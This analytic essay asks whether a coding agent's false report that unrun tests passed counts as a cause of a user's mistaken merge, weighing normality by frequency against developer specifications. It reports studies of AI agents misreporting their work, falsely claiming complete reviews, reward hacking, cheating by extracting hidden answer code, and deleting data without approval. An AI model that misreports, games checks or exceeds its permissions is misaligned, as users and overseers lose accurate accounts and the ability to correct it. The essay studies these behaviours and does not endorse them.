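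A person's agent-level norm is based on that person's own past behavior. A model runs as many copies at once, and a copy often starts with no memory of what the others did. The copy that misreported to our user may never have reported on tests before. Its usual behavior is therefore a rate across other runs of the same model, which we could regard as either one agent's past or a population of very similar agents.

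It is also unclear what counts as the agent. A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of new models, believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. A model's cheating rate in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

### The same report in two reference classes

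Suppose a company collects 2,000 of its coding agent's reports about tests and checks each one against the log. The counts below are invented.

| Situation | Reports | False reports | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could run the tests | 1,800 | 0 | 0% |
| The agent could not run the tests | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| All cases | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |

False reports are rare among all 2,000 reports, so the default is an accurate report, which in the coding case means R = 0. Among the 200 cases where the agent could not run the tests, perhaps because the project's software would not install, 80% of reports are false, so the default is R = 1. It is then unusual for an agent to admit that it ran no tests, which makes the witness for the false report less normal than the actual world.

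Our coding agent never ran the tests, but the story doesn't specify whether it could have, so we can't tell which row it belongs to. If it could have run them, it belongs with the 1,800 cases, where a false report has never occurred. The default for R therefore depends on whether the tests could run, and the causal model has no variable for that.

The penguin example suggests that we should prefer the narrower class, because it uses more of what we know. But we can always narrow the class further by adding another detail. If we count only cases where the tests would not run, the user was in a hurry and the log was 400 lines long, we may be left with one case in which the agent misreported, which gives a rate of 100%. A workable rule is to add a detail only if it changes the rate and leaves enough cases to estimate the new rate. Whether the tests could run meets both requirements here.

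This rule still leaves open whose information we should use. We know from the log that the tests never ran, but the user sees only a message that they passed, and she cannot tell whether the agent was able to run them. For her, the relevant rate is the share of false reports among all such messages, which is at least 8% and probably not much more. We need the wide class to judge what she could expect and the narrow one to judge how the agent usually acts in the situation it faced.

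The default also depends on how we describe the event. The 8% comes from counting only the false messages that the tests passed. If we counted the true ones as well, R = 1 might be the default even over all 2,000 cases.

### Estimating a rate from real work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, estimated how often coding agents give inaccurate accounts of real work. They defined a report as unfaithful if at least one claim in it conflicts with the record of what the agent did or goes beyond what that record establishes. A claim is not unfaithful merely because no test backs it up.

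They then drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took at most one report from each. This keeps the reports roughly independent, since an agent that misreports once in a conversation may well do so again. Thirty-three sessions had no report. Of the 467 reports from the remaining sessions, the researchers excluded 16 as out of scope and another 16 because they could not decide whether they were in scope, leaving 435. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another checked the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%).

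The last step is to say how uncertain the rate is. For k cases out of n, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The interval for 162 out of 435 is about 33% to 42%. For the invented counts, it is about 74% to 85% for 160 out of 200 and about 7% to 9% for 160 out of 2,000. Both of these intervals are far from 50%, so sampling error cannot explain why the default flips.

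The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the 16 undecided reports had all belonged in the sample, the rate could have been anywhere from 36% to 39%. The interval also doesn't account for possible differences between the developers in SWE-chat and other users.

The precision and recall that Yang and colleagues give for a detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims in their reports were unfaithful. The share of unfaithful reports is higher because one unfaithful claim makes a whole report unfaithful. The 37% also covers much more than false reports about tests. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong branch and reported that it was done. The two kinds of claim closest to our case, misstating whether an action happened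 and misstating the outcome of a check, made up 34 of the 339 (10%).

A collection of complaints like this one shows what misreports look like, but not how often they occur, because it leaves out the reports that nobody challenged. Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior. Because that figure is a share of the misaligned episodes rather than of all reports, the share of reports that were false could be much smaller.

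Reading logs by hand is slow, so larger estimates will rely on automatic detectors. Yang and colleagues' detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancel, so it would flag about 96 claims for every 100 unfaithful ones. In a class where misreporting is rare, false alarms would outnumber misses, because the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful claims and would still do so if every claim were true.

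### Rates that evaluators measured in 2026

The data from Smyth and colleagues can be narrowed in the same way as the invented counts. For their test, OverclaimBench, they asked twelve models to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran each model 20 times per scenario. Each model could take in all the files in a scenario at once, so the agents could have read everything. The researchers used the tool records to work out which files each agent had opened, counting a file if even one line unique to it reached the model. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether the agent's report claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or failed to mention it. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

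Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs. The table shows how often agents explicitly and falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, as a share of all runs and of incomplete reviews. The last column also counts incomplete reviews in which the agent did not mention the unopened files.

| Model | False claims, all runs | False claims, incomplete reviews | False claims or silence, incomplete reviews |
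|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.0% | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31.0% | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 34.1% | 90.2% |
| Grok-4.6 | 8.0% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| All twelve models | 35.9% | 52.8% | 80.4% |

Claude Fable 5 made a false claim in 39 of its 100 runs, all of them among its 53 incomplete reviews. The 95% interval for the rate is about 30% to 49% across all runs and 60% to 84% across incomplete reviews. These intervals lie on opposite sides of one half, so the default depends on which runs are counted, as it does in the invented case. The rate moves from below half to above half for nine of the twelve models, though only just for GLM-5.3. That model made 31 false claims in 60 incomplete reviews, and the resulting interval of about 39% to 64% does not determine a default. A normality ordering can reflect this by leaving the two worlds incomparable.

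Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but in another 54 it did not mention the gap, so it usually misreports only if silence counts as misreporting. In the coding model, R is either a false claim or an admission, so a modeler would need to add a third value for a report that does not mention the tests. Grok-4.6 also shows that the two kinds of typicality can differ. An explicit false claim about an incomplete review is unusual for this model but slightly more common than not across all twelve models.

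Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews with scattered evidence partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, and they warn against applying their rates to all agentic tasks. Agents may behave quite differently on other work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) evaluated four coding agents on tasks that called for new tests. The two agents whose tool calls the author could read ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps.

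OpenAI uses simulation to estimate how often its own models behave in particular ways. For the system card of GPT-5.6 Sol, which describes the model's risks and test results, OpenAI took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had each model continue them. It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will misrepresent the completion of its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. To check the method, OpenAI compared simulated rates for GPT-5.5 with the model's actual rates in use. The median error was a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would make a true rate of 20 in 100,000 appear as 30 or 13. The comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than either estimated rate, because both models went through the same simulation.

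In OpenAI's simulations of coding sessions within the company, GPT-5.6 Sol also took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. In one incident, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew that it had not. OpenAI rates most overstated claims of success as low severity, so the rise in serious actions does not measure misreporting. The comparison does show that a model can improve on its predecessor in one reference class and do worse in another.

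METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

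METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. When it counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, and the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks had no data left. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

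Cheating on a task is different from misreporting it, but anyone who estimates a misreporting rate has to make a similar choice about how to count silence and ambiguous reports. Rates from tests may also differ from rates in use, because a model that recognizes a test can behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

In newer tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, models varied widely in how often they reward hacked, meaning they got a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the rates over 25 scenarios ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reward hacking is typical for Gemini 3.8 Flash in these scenarios and very atypical for GPT-6.2 Astra, so an average of their rates would not describe how either model usually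 behaves.

### The case for counting

People who disagree about a statistical default can often settle the matter by collecting more data. Yang et al. and Smyth et al. state what they counted as a misreport, so a critic can apply another definition to the same kind of record. Researchers can estimate a default without first agreeing on whose rules the agent should follow, even if the model's developer has published no specification.

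A statistical default is also useful for prediction. Halpern and Hitchcock observe that inferences from defaults succeed only to the extent that the default is statistically normal. A user deciding whether to open the log needs to know how often reports like this one are false, which she can't learn from a rule against false reports. Rates can also help her judge what she risks by not looking. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files under review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

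Causal judgments may also serve partly to help people predict. Halpern and Hitchcock cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who argues that these judgments pick out dependencies that carry over to other situations, so it makes sense to focus on what makes a difference in normal circumstances. If coding agents nearly always misreport when the tests won't run, such cases differ mostly in whether the user checks. Someone who wants to avoid the next bad merge therefore has a reason to cite the user's failure to check as the cause.

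### When training makes misreporting normal

The main objection is that a developer can create the statistical norm. If graders reward reports that look successful, training increasingly favors false reports as tasks get harder, because doing the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it does not. False reports then become the model's usual response to hard tasks. Under the normality condition, they stop counting as a cause of the user's mistake, so training a model more thoroughly to misreport makes each misreport easier to excuse.

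Smyth and colleagues think that training may work this way, though they did not test it. They cite OpenAI's explanation that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. In 93.6% of those runs, they either made that claim or did not mention the gap.

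Livengood's example of the unreliable neighbor raises the same worry on a smaller scale. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that people will assign some of the responsibility to the homeowner for relying on the neighbor. This reply does not transfer easily to the coding case, because the homeowner knows that the neighbor is unreliable. The user may know that about 8% of the agent's reports are false, which makes it fairly reasonable to trust one. But she cannot know that her report is in the class where 80% are false, because the evidence that the tests would not run is in a log she has not opened.

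A user who has read OpenAI's advice to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work, particularly on long tasks, is closer to the homeowner's position. But unlike the neighbor, who made her own reputation, the model got its habits from its developer. If a habit excuses the agent and a published warning shifts responsibility to the user, the developer benefits from both the habit it trained and the warning it issued.

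Sytsma and colleagues suspect that "everybody was doing it" may help to explain what a person did, but that people don't generally accept it as reducing her responsibility. They think that a person's own habit makes matters worse if she could have known the danger. If a habitual jaywalker and an occasional one each cause an accident in the same way, they consider the habitual jaywalker more to blame, because her pattern of behavior made an eventual accident more likely. On this reasoning, an 80% rate of false reports counts against the agent, or against whoever trained it.

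The jaywalker example is about blame, so it bears on causation only if the two are closely connected. Sytsma and colleagues think they are, because they take ordinary causal statements about agents to express judgments of responsibility. Someone who separates causation from blame, as Halpern and Hitchcock do for the unreliable neighbor, can agree about the jaywalker and still use frequency to set the default.

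A defender of statistical defaults could also widen the reference class. False reports are rare among all 2,000, and perhaps among those of human programmers, so the agent's report is abnormal again. But the narrow class better predicts what the agent will do when the tests won't run, and prediction was a main reason for using frequencies. A defender who gives up the better prediction for a more acceptable verdict needs a reason to use the wider class, and the frequencies do not provide one.

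## Defaults taken from the developer's specification

A developer can train a model into a habit and also forbid that habit in writing. If we define the coding agent's default as what it was supposed to do, a rule against false reports makes an accurate report the default, however often the agent breaks the rule. The 80% rate of false reports in the invented company then has no effect on the default.

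An employee's rule might come from a contract or a staff handbook, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is its developer's specification. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic calls the corresponding document for its Claude models a constitution.

### From a rule to a ranking

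To get a default from a specification, we find the version in force when the agent made its report, pick out the clauses that cover what the agent did, and check whether they forbid, permit or require each value of the variable. We then turn the results into a normality ordering.

Only two worlds matter for the agent's report. Written as (R, C, B), they are the actual world (1, 0, 1) and the witness (0, 0, 0), in which the agent admits that it ran no tests. The log stays closed in both, and B follows from the equation, so which world is more normal depends on the default for R.

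| What the rules do with a claim that unrun tests passed | Ranking | Is the report a cause of the merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid it | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) | Yes, and its witness is more normal than the actual world |
| Permit both the claim and the admission | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 0, 1) | Yes, but its witness is only as normal as the actual world |
| Require it | (1, 0, 1) ≻ (0, 0, 0) | No |

A permitted false report is still a cause, because the normality condition requires only that the witness be at least as normal as the actual world. Halpern considered a stricter condition, under which a permitted report would not be a cause, but dropped it because of the 6–5 election. Forbidding the report raises its grade as a cause, which matters when we compare it with the user's failure to open the log.

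Few developers would require false reports in general, but a particular instruction might require them. Suppose a company wants to know whether its programmers read the logs, so it tells its agent to occasionally claim that tests passed when it had not run them. A programmer believes one of the claims and merges the code. If the company's instruction sets the default, the witness is less normal than the actual world, so the report did not cause the merge and the agent did not deceive the programmer. This is hard to accept, since the company gave the instruction to see who could be fooled. Beckers and Vennekens objected that the normality condition stops typical events from being causes, and the same objection applies to required events.

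In the table, the agent either claims that the tests passed or admits that it didn't run them, so forbidding the claim amounts to requiring the admission. But agents often don't mention skipped tests. Suppose we give R its third value, for a report that does not mention the tests, and the user takes this to mean that they passed. A rule against claiming that unrun tests passed makes the false claim abnormal but ranks silence and admission equally, so silence is a cause of the merge in the same way as a permitted claim. A rule requiring agents to disclose skipped checks makes admission the only default, so silence departs from the norm and gets a higher grade.

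### Rules that already depend on causes

The seemingly obvious rule here, "Do not deceive users", is circular in the same way as "don't cause problems", because deceiving the user includes causing her decision.

We could try to escape the circle by assuming each answer in turn and checking whether it is consistent. Suppose that the case meets every other part of the definition of deception. If the report deceives, the rule forbids it, so the default is R = 0, the witness counts, and the report is a cause, which is consistent with the assumption. If the report does not deceive, the rule does not forbid it, and if no other rule covers it, the two values of R tie. A tie is enough for the witness to count, so the report is a cause and therefore deceives, which contradicts the assumption.

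Only the first answer is consistent, but the rule did not affect the verdict. Any false report that passes the but-for test would get the same verdict, because the normality condition never excludes one. The result is worse if we use the agent's habits to set the default wherever the rule gives none. For an agent that usually misreports, assuming that the report does not deceive gives the default R = 1. This excludes the witness, so the report does not deceive, as we assumed. Both answers are now consistent, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

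Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a university department with a policy on who may take pens from the receptionist's desk. We can tell whether a professor broke the policy without knowing whether anyone later needed a pen. We can compare several possible rules for the coding agent in the same way.

| Rule | What we must know to apply it |
|---|---|
| Do not deceive users | Whether the report caused the user's decision |
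| Do not lie | What the agent believed when it reported |
| Do not report a test as passed unless it ran | What the agent reported and what the log shows |

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi listed "Do not lie" among the rules in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec. This rule avoids the circularity, because a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. But applying it requires judging what the agent believes. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioral test for belief, an agent that reports success regardless of what happened believes neither that the tests passed nor that they didn't. If lying means asserting what one believes to be false, this agent does not lie, although it may still deceive.

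The rule about tests is the easiest to apply but also to get around. An agent could write "the changes are ready to merge" and give the user the same false belief without mentioning tests. A specification that relied on such narrow rules would need many of them.

### When the specification is silent, vague or in conflict

A specification may not address what the agent did. It can be read as permitting whatever it does not forbid, in which case the two values of R tie and the report is a cause. It can also be read as leaving the two values unranked, which makes the two worlds incomparable. The witness is then not at least as normal as the actual world, so the report is not a cause. The verdict therefore depends on the difference between a tie and incomparability, which Halpern and Hitchcock insist on.

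It seems better to treat silence as permission when the document covers the subject and leaves an option open. For instance, rules about reporting test results might let the agent choose how much detail to give. When the document doesn't cover the subject at all, its silence is no reason to rank the worlds as equal or to excuse the agent, and we would do better to look for another norm.

OpenAI's agentic principles of September 2025 show how large the gaps can be. As OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe them, an agent should "minimize and disclose irreversible actions" and act only within a scope agreed with the user. An agent clearly breaks the disclosure principle if it deletes a database without telling the user. Our coding agent's fault concerns a skipped test run, which is an omission and is not irreversible. Applying the principle to this case requires arguing from its purpose,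 which is presumably to let the user know what has happened to her project.

Vague rules raise a similar difficulty. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to its specification called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A rule as general as that heading clearly counts against claiming that unrun tests passed. It is harder to apply to a report that "the tests should pass", a prediction that a hurried reader may take as a result. For such reports, a modeler can leave the two values unranked or give the hedged claim an intermediate value. The first choice stops the report from being a cause and the second usually does not, so the modeler has to justify the choice.

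OpenAI uses its Chain of Command to decide which instructions apply when its own conflict with those of users or of companies building products on its models. OpenAI calls these companies developers, but calling them operators avoids confusion with the model's developer. Since September 2025, the order of authority has been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Nobody can override the Root-level parts of the specification in any conversation.

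The level of a rule can therefore determine the default. Suppose an operator instructs its coding agent to end every report with the line "All checks passed". The February 2025 list put "Do not lie" at the user level, below an operator's instructions. If this order alone determined the default, the operator's instruction would require R = 1, so the false report would not be a cause. If a Root rule also forbade the line, the default would be R = 0, and the report would be a cause of the highest grade. The user sees the same line in both cases and may not know about the operator's instruction.

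The default can also differ between products that use the same model. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits that customization in its own products will not override any principle above the Guideline level, except where the law requires it. Operators must follow OpenAI's usage policies, but OpenAI only encourages them to make the same commitment. A false report in OpenAI's own product might therefore break a public commitment that another company using the same model never made.

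In October 2025, OpenAI also revised its specification to let a model treat instructions in relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. Suppose a project file contains an instruction for coding agents to write "tests passed" in every summary. A user who asks whether the tests passed wants to know the result, so following the instruction would go against her intention. The file has no authority over the report, and R = 0 remains the default.

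### Law, morality and proper function

Institutional policy is the closest match to a specification among the prescriptive norms that Halpern and Hitchcock list. Law, morality and proper function could also set the default for R, and their defaults sometimes differ from the specification's.

Law has the advantage that the developer does not write it, but it mostly imposes duties on people and companies. If a false test report costs the user money, a court may have to decide what the company that sold the agent owed her, but its decision need not settle what the agent should have reported. By making an exception for legal compliance, OpenAI accepts that the law can override some of its own principles.

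Ordinary morality covers false statements that no law or written rule mentions. Halpern and Hitchcock note that many people think lying can be wrong even when nobody has made a rule against it. But moral rules may not apply to a program. Someone who denies that a coding agent can do wrong could still take the default from what a person in its place ought to report. This gives R = 0 without blaming the agent.

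A norm of proper function avoids the question of whether the AI is a moral agent. A fuel gauge that always reads full is broken, and so is a test report that does not depend on the test results. On this view, R = 0 is the default even if the specification does not cover the case or an operator asks for the line "All checks passed".

But we still have to decide what the agent's function is. If we base it on what the developer designed the agent to do, we are relying on the developer's intentions again. If we base it on what training selected for, and the graders rewarded convincing summaries, then the agent's function would be to produce convincing summaries, and it would be working properly when it gave a false report. The most defensible basis is probably what users need test reports for, because people relied on them for the same purpose before language models wrote them.

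Apart from the law, these norms all favor an admission in our case. They differ in the company's exercise, where the company's instruction requires the false claim. Morality might permit the claim if the programmers had agreed to such exercises, but it would still be a defective report under a norm of proper function. Whoever builds the model therefore has to name the norm as well as the default.

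### Duties and absences in Audita

Some researchers put rules into their judgments of artificial agents without ranking worlds. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that investigates accidents involving groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. The parties sign each message, and the system stores it in a record that nobody can alter undetected. The system then builds a structural causal model of the accident and looks for actual causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. It also grades these causes, so two commands that were each enough to cause the harm get 1/2 each.

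The rules affect the model at two points, starting with the choice of variables. The model has a variable for each verified message in the history of the accident, and an absence variable for each action that some party had a duty to take and didn't. For example, if a supervisor had a duty to issue a halt order and never did, the missing order is an event in the model and can be a cause. An omitted action that nobody had a duty to take gets no variable.

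In the coding case, suppose the project requires whoever merges code to read the agent's log first. The user's failure to open the log then gets an absence variable and can be a cause of the merge. Without the requirement, that failure cannot be a cause, and neither can the silence of colleagues whom nobody asked to review the change. This matches McGrath's view of omissions. Du and Chen reach this result by leaving variables out of the model, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock include them and rank worlds by normality.

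The second point comes after the causal analysis, when Audita gives each party a verdict with the four parts of a negligence claim: whether it had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. Audita finds a party culpable only if it both breached a duty and was a cause. An agent that followed its rules can therefore cause harm without being culpable, and one that broke a rule without affecting the outcome is in breach but not responsible for the outcome.

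Du and Chen count a duty only if a computation can check it from the party's own messages, the actions it failed to take and the inputs it acted on. The check may not use the correct answer to the task or another party's accusations. "Do not deceive users" fails this test, since applying it requires knowing what the user did because of the report. "Do not report a test as passed unless it ran" passes if the record includes the output of the agent's tools. This is much the same restriction as Halpern and Hitchcock's, although Du and Chen's aim was to prevent parties from framing one another.

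Du and Chen prove that under such duties, Audita never finds a rule-following party culpable, even if others conspire against it. For example, a conspirator could act harmfully only when an innocent agent has sent a certain message, which makes that message a but-for cause of the harm. They staged such attacks in 600 simulated incidents. In each, the innocent agent's causal involvement rose to the maximum, but Audita did not find it culpable.

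They also prove that if agents that follow their rules can still make honest mistakes, no standard of this kind can both clear every rule-following agent and catch every wrong output that caused harm. Suppose the coding agent unknowingly tested an old copy of the code and reported that the tests passed, and the user merged broken code because of that report. A standard based on the record clears the agent. To catch the error, the auditor would have to work out whether the new code was correct, which means redoing the agent's task.

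Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. One agent had a declared duty about how to combine the others' answers. In 138 of 145 failures, this agent and the one that had made the error were joint causes, so naming a single culprit would have left one out. Audita's responsibility scores were off by 0.170 on average, and by 0.408 when the duties were removed. However, Du and Chen used the same duties to define the correct scores, so a method that ignored them was bound to do worse. The result therefore shows that the duties change the verdicts, but not that they improve them.

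A more informative result came from 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. Language models asked to find the culprit always named someone, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer, while Audita never named anyone. Du and Chen also generated these accidents in their own simulator, and they have not yet tested the system on physical robots or on software in commercial use.

### The expected move

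George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, build a rule into their measure of causation. They study agents that share a space, such as a robot and a pedestrian on the same path. Each agent has a *move de rigueur*, the action that norms lead us to expect of it. This might be to keep its speed and direction, or to give way as models of pedestrian behavior predict. An agent's move depends on all the agents' starting positions and speeds, but not on what the other agents do next.

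Let V be the range of moves open to the pedestrian that do not end in a collision. The robot's causal responsibility for the pedestrian's path is

(V if the robot makes the expected move − V given what the robot actually did) / V if the robot makes the expected move.

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the result is kept between −1 and 1. In one example, the robot cuts across the pedestrian's path, leaving 30% fewer safe moves than if it had gone straight, and scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which leaves the robot more room than expected, and scores −0.1. A negative score means an agent was courteous.

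An agent that makes the expected move scores 0 by definition, however much it gets in the way. George and colleagues show how much the score depends on the chosen norm by scoring the same movements under different norms. In their example, one agent meets two others head-on, and all three give way. If the norm is to hold one's course, giving way counts as courteous. If the norm is for everyone to move to the left, an agent that steps aside to the right restricts the agent coming toward it and gets a positive score.

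Like the but-for test, the measure misses a cause when another would have produced the same outcome. If two agents rush at a third standing between them, each scores 0, because the other would have hit the third anyway. A false report would also score 0 if a badge wrongly showed that the tests had passed.

The measure also doesn't apply directly to the coding case, because a false report does not physically prevent the user from doing anything, including opening the log. George and colleagues allow other definitions of a feasible action, so one might count only the options that she has reason to consider, though measuring those would be much harder than checking for collisions. We can still use the method of comparison, taking an admission that the agent ran no tests as the expected move and asking what difference it made that the agent did something else.

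All three frameworks give weight to rules, but they treat an agent that did what its rules required differently.

| Framework | What the rule determines | Verdict on a false report that the rules required |
|---|---|---|
| Normality ordering | Which witnesses count | Not a cause |
| Audita | Which omissions are in the model, and who is in breach | Can be a cause, but the agent is not culpable |
| Move de rigueur | The action with which we compare the actual one | No causal responsibility |

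Audita handles the company's exercise best. Under it, the verdict would be that the agent's claim led the programmer to merge the code and that the agent broke no rule in making it. Under the other two frameworks, one can conclude that the agent broke no rule only by denying that its claim led to the merge.

### The developer writes the standard

When the default comes from a specification, the developer writes the rule by which others judge its product, and can also change that rule. OpenAI's release notes list four revisions of its specification between September 2025 and August 2026, and a revision that turned a prohibition into a permission would lower the grade of every false report it covered. When Du and Chen changed only the standard in their own system and kept the causal facts fixed, the finding of culpability reversed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always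 be reported with the standard behind it. For a specification, that means giving the version and date.

A rule can also be secret. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* pointed out that unless a company commits to keep publishing the full document, it could later adopt a secret version without breaking any promise. The commenter also worried that models used only inside the company might follow a different specification. If they did, outsiders could not look up the default that applied when such a model made a false report.

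Evidence about whether a model follows its specification also comes largely from the developer. OpenAI has published an evaluation covering every part of its specification that concerns text-only interactions. It describes the result as a low-resolution view because the prompt set is small for the specification's scope and consists of simple, everyday requests. For agents that act on a user's behalf, as ours does, OpenAI relies on other, internal tests.

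Some features of specifications limit the problem. A published rule is harder to change unnoticed than a model's habits, because anyone can compare two versions of a document, while a change in training is visible only in the model's later behavior. Weakening the rule to a permission would not clear the agent, because a permitted false report is still a cause. The developer would have to openly require false reports, or leave a gap and persuade people to read it as incomparability. OpenAI also uses public input in some revisions, including the September 2025 revision, though the company still decides what to adopt.

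A more basic objection is that a company's document should not affect what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate the general worry that norms make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent and vague. They accept that judgments of actual causation have all these features. But the ordering does not affect the equations, so revising the specification can change whether we call the report a cause, but not what would have happened if the agent had admitted that it never ran the tests.

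As a practical safeguard, Du and Chen propose testing for breach against two standards: a specification, and what a reasonable agent would have done. If a false report breaches only the second, this shows a weakness in the specification and does not clear the agent. However, someone has to write down before the incident what a reasonable agent would do, in a form that an auditor can check against the record. If the developer writes this standard too, it is no more independent than the specification.

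## How the verdicts differ, and what combining the norms does

An agent's habits and its developer's rules can give opposite defaults for the same false report. We can see when this changes the verdict by comparing six cases. False reports are either common in the relevant reference class, meaning more than half of all reports, or rare, and in each case the rules may forbid, permit or require them.

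We assume for now that the user's default under both norms is to leave the log closed (C = 0), because users rarely open it and the project tells them to rely on the agent's summary for routine changes. If we write worlds as (R, C, B), the actual world is (1, 0, 1) and the witness for the user's omission is (1, 1, 0). This witness has the same value of R and a less typical value of C, so it is less normal than the actual world whatever the agent usually does, and the omission is not a cause. The report is a cause if its witness (0, 0, 0), in which the agent admits that it ran no tests, is at least as normal as the actual world.

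### Six combinations of habit and rule

The table gives the verdict on the report under each norm and under two ways of combining them. The double test accepts a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual world both by frequency and by rule. The rule-first test ranks the worlds by rule and uses frequency only to break ties.

| False reports are | The rules | By frequency | By rule | Double test | Rule-first test |
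|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Forbid them | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Common | Permit them | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Common | Require them | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Rare | Forbid them | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Rare | Permit them | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Rare | Require them | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

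The frequency verdict depends only on whether false reports are rare, and the rule verdict depends only on whether the rules require them. The two verdicts differ in three of the six cases.

The invented company's agent misreported 80% of the time when the tests would not run, so its misreport was common, though forbidden. The misreport counts as a cause of the merge under the prescriptive norm but not under the statistical norm.

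The pen story that Knobe and Fraser wrote for an experiment has the same conflict. A department allows its administrative assistants to take pens from the receptionist's desk but expects professors to buy their own. In practice, both groups typically take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Judged only by frequency, neither act was unusual, so neither caused the problem. Halpern and Hitchcock go by the policy instead and conclude that the professor's act is the better cause. They do not discuss the fact that professors typically take pens too.

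Suppose a team lets its agents write "tests passed" without a new run when a change affects only comments, since comments rarely break anything. The report is then both common and permitted. An agent may also say that it skipped the run, but most don't. A new programmer who doesn't know the custom merges such a change, believing the tests ran on it. If normality is judged by frequency, the report did not cause her mistake, because agents rarely say they skipped the run. If it is judged by the team's rules, the report did cause it, though the witness, in which the agent says it skipped the run, is only as normal as the actual world. The rule verdict seems to describe what happened better, because she got the false belief from the agent's message. The frequency verdict is more useful as advice, since the team would probably sooner explain the custom to newcomers than change it.

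Suppose a company tests its programmers by having its agent make a planned false claim in one report out of fifty. The false report is a cause under the statistical norm, because it is rare, but not under the prescriptive norm, because it is required. The statistical norm gives the more plausible verdict.

Neither norm does better in every case, and both can lead to the same verdict even when it is hard to accept. If an operator makes its agent end every report with "All checks passed", the line is both usual and required, so it doesn't count as a cause of the merge under either norm, even if every user who reads it believes it.

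### When everything that happened was usual

Suppose the agent usually misreports and users usually leave the log closed, and we rank worlds by frequency alone. Three of the four worlds that obey the equation B = R × (1 − C) contain no mistaken merge. In (0, 0, 0) the agent does something unusual, in (1, 1, 0) the user does, and in (0, 1, 0) they both do, so all three are less normal than the actual world. Any witness for the report, the unopened log, or the two together would have to be one of these three worlds, so no witness is admissible. The merge therefore has no cause among the model's variables, although it would not have happened if either the agent or the user had acted differently.

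Halpern and Hitchcock answered a referee who, like Beckers and Vennekens, worried that typical events could never be causes. They accept that the equations treat all necessary conditions alike. But they think the concept of actual causation is useful partly because it is selective, and they cite Hitchcock and Knobe's argument that we use it to find good targets for corrective action. John Stuart Mill and David Lewis thought picking out one necessary condition as "the" cause has no philosophical basis. On Lewis's view, norms influence only which causes we mention, so the report and the unopened log would both be causes here, and neither would stand out.

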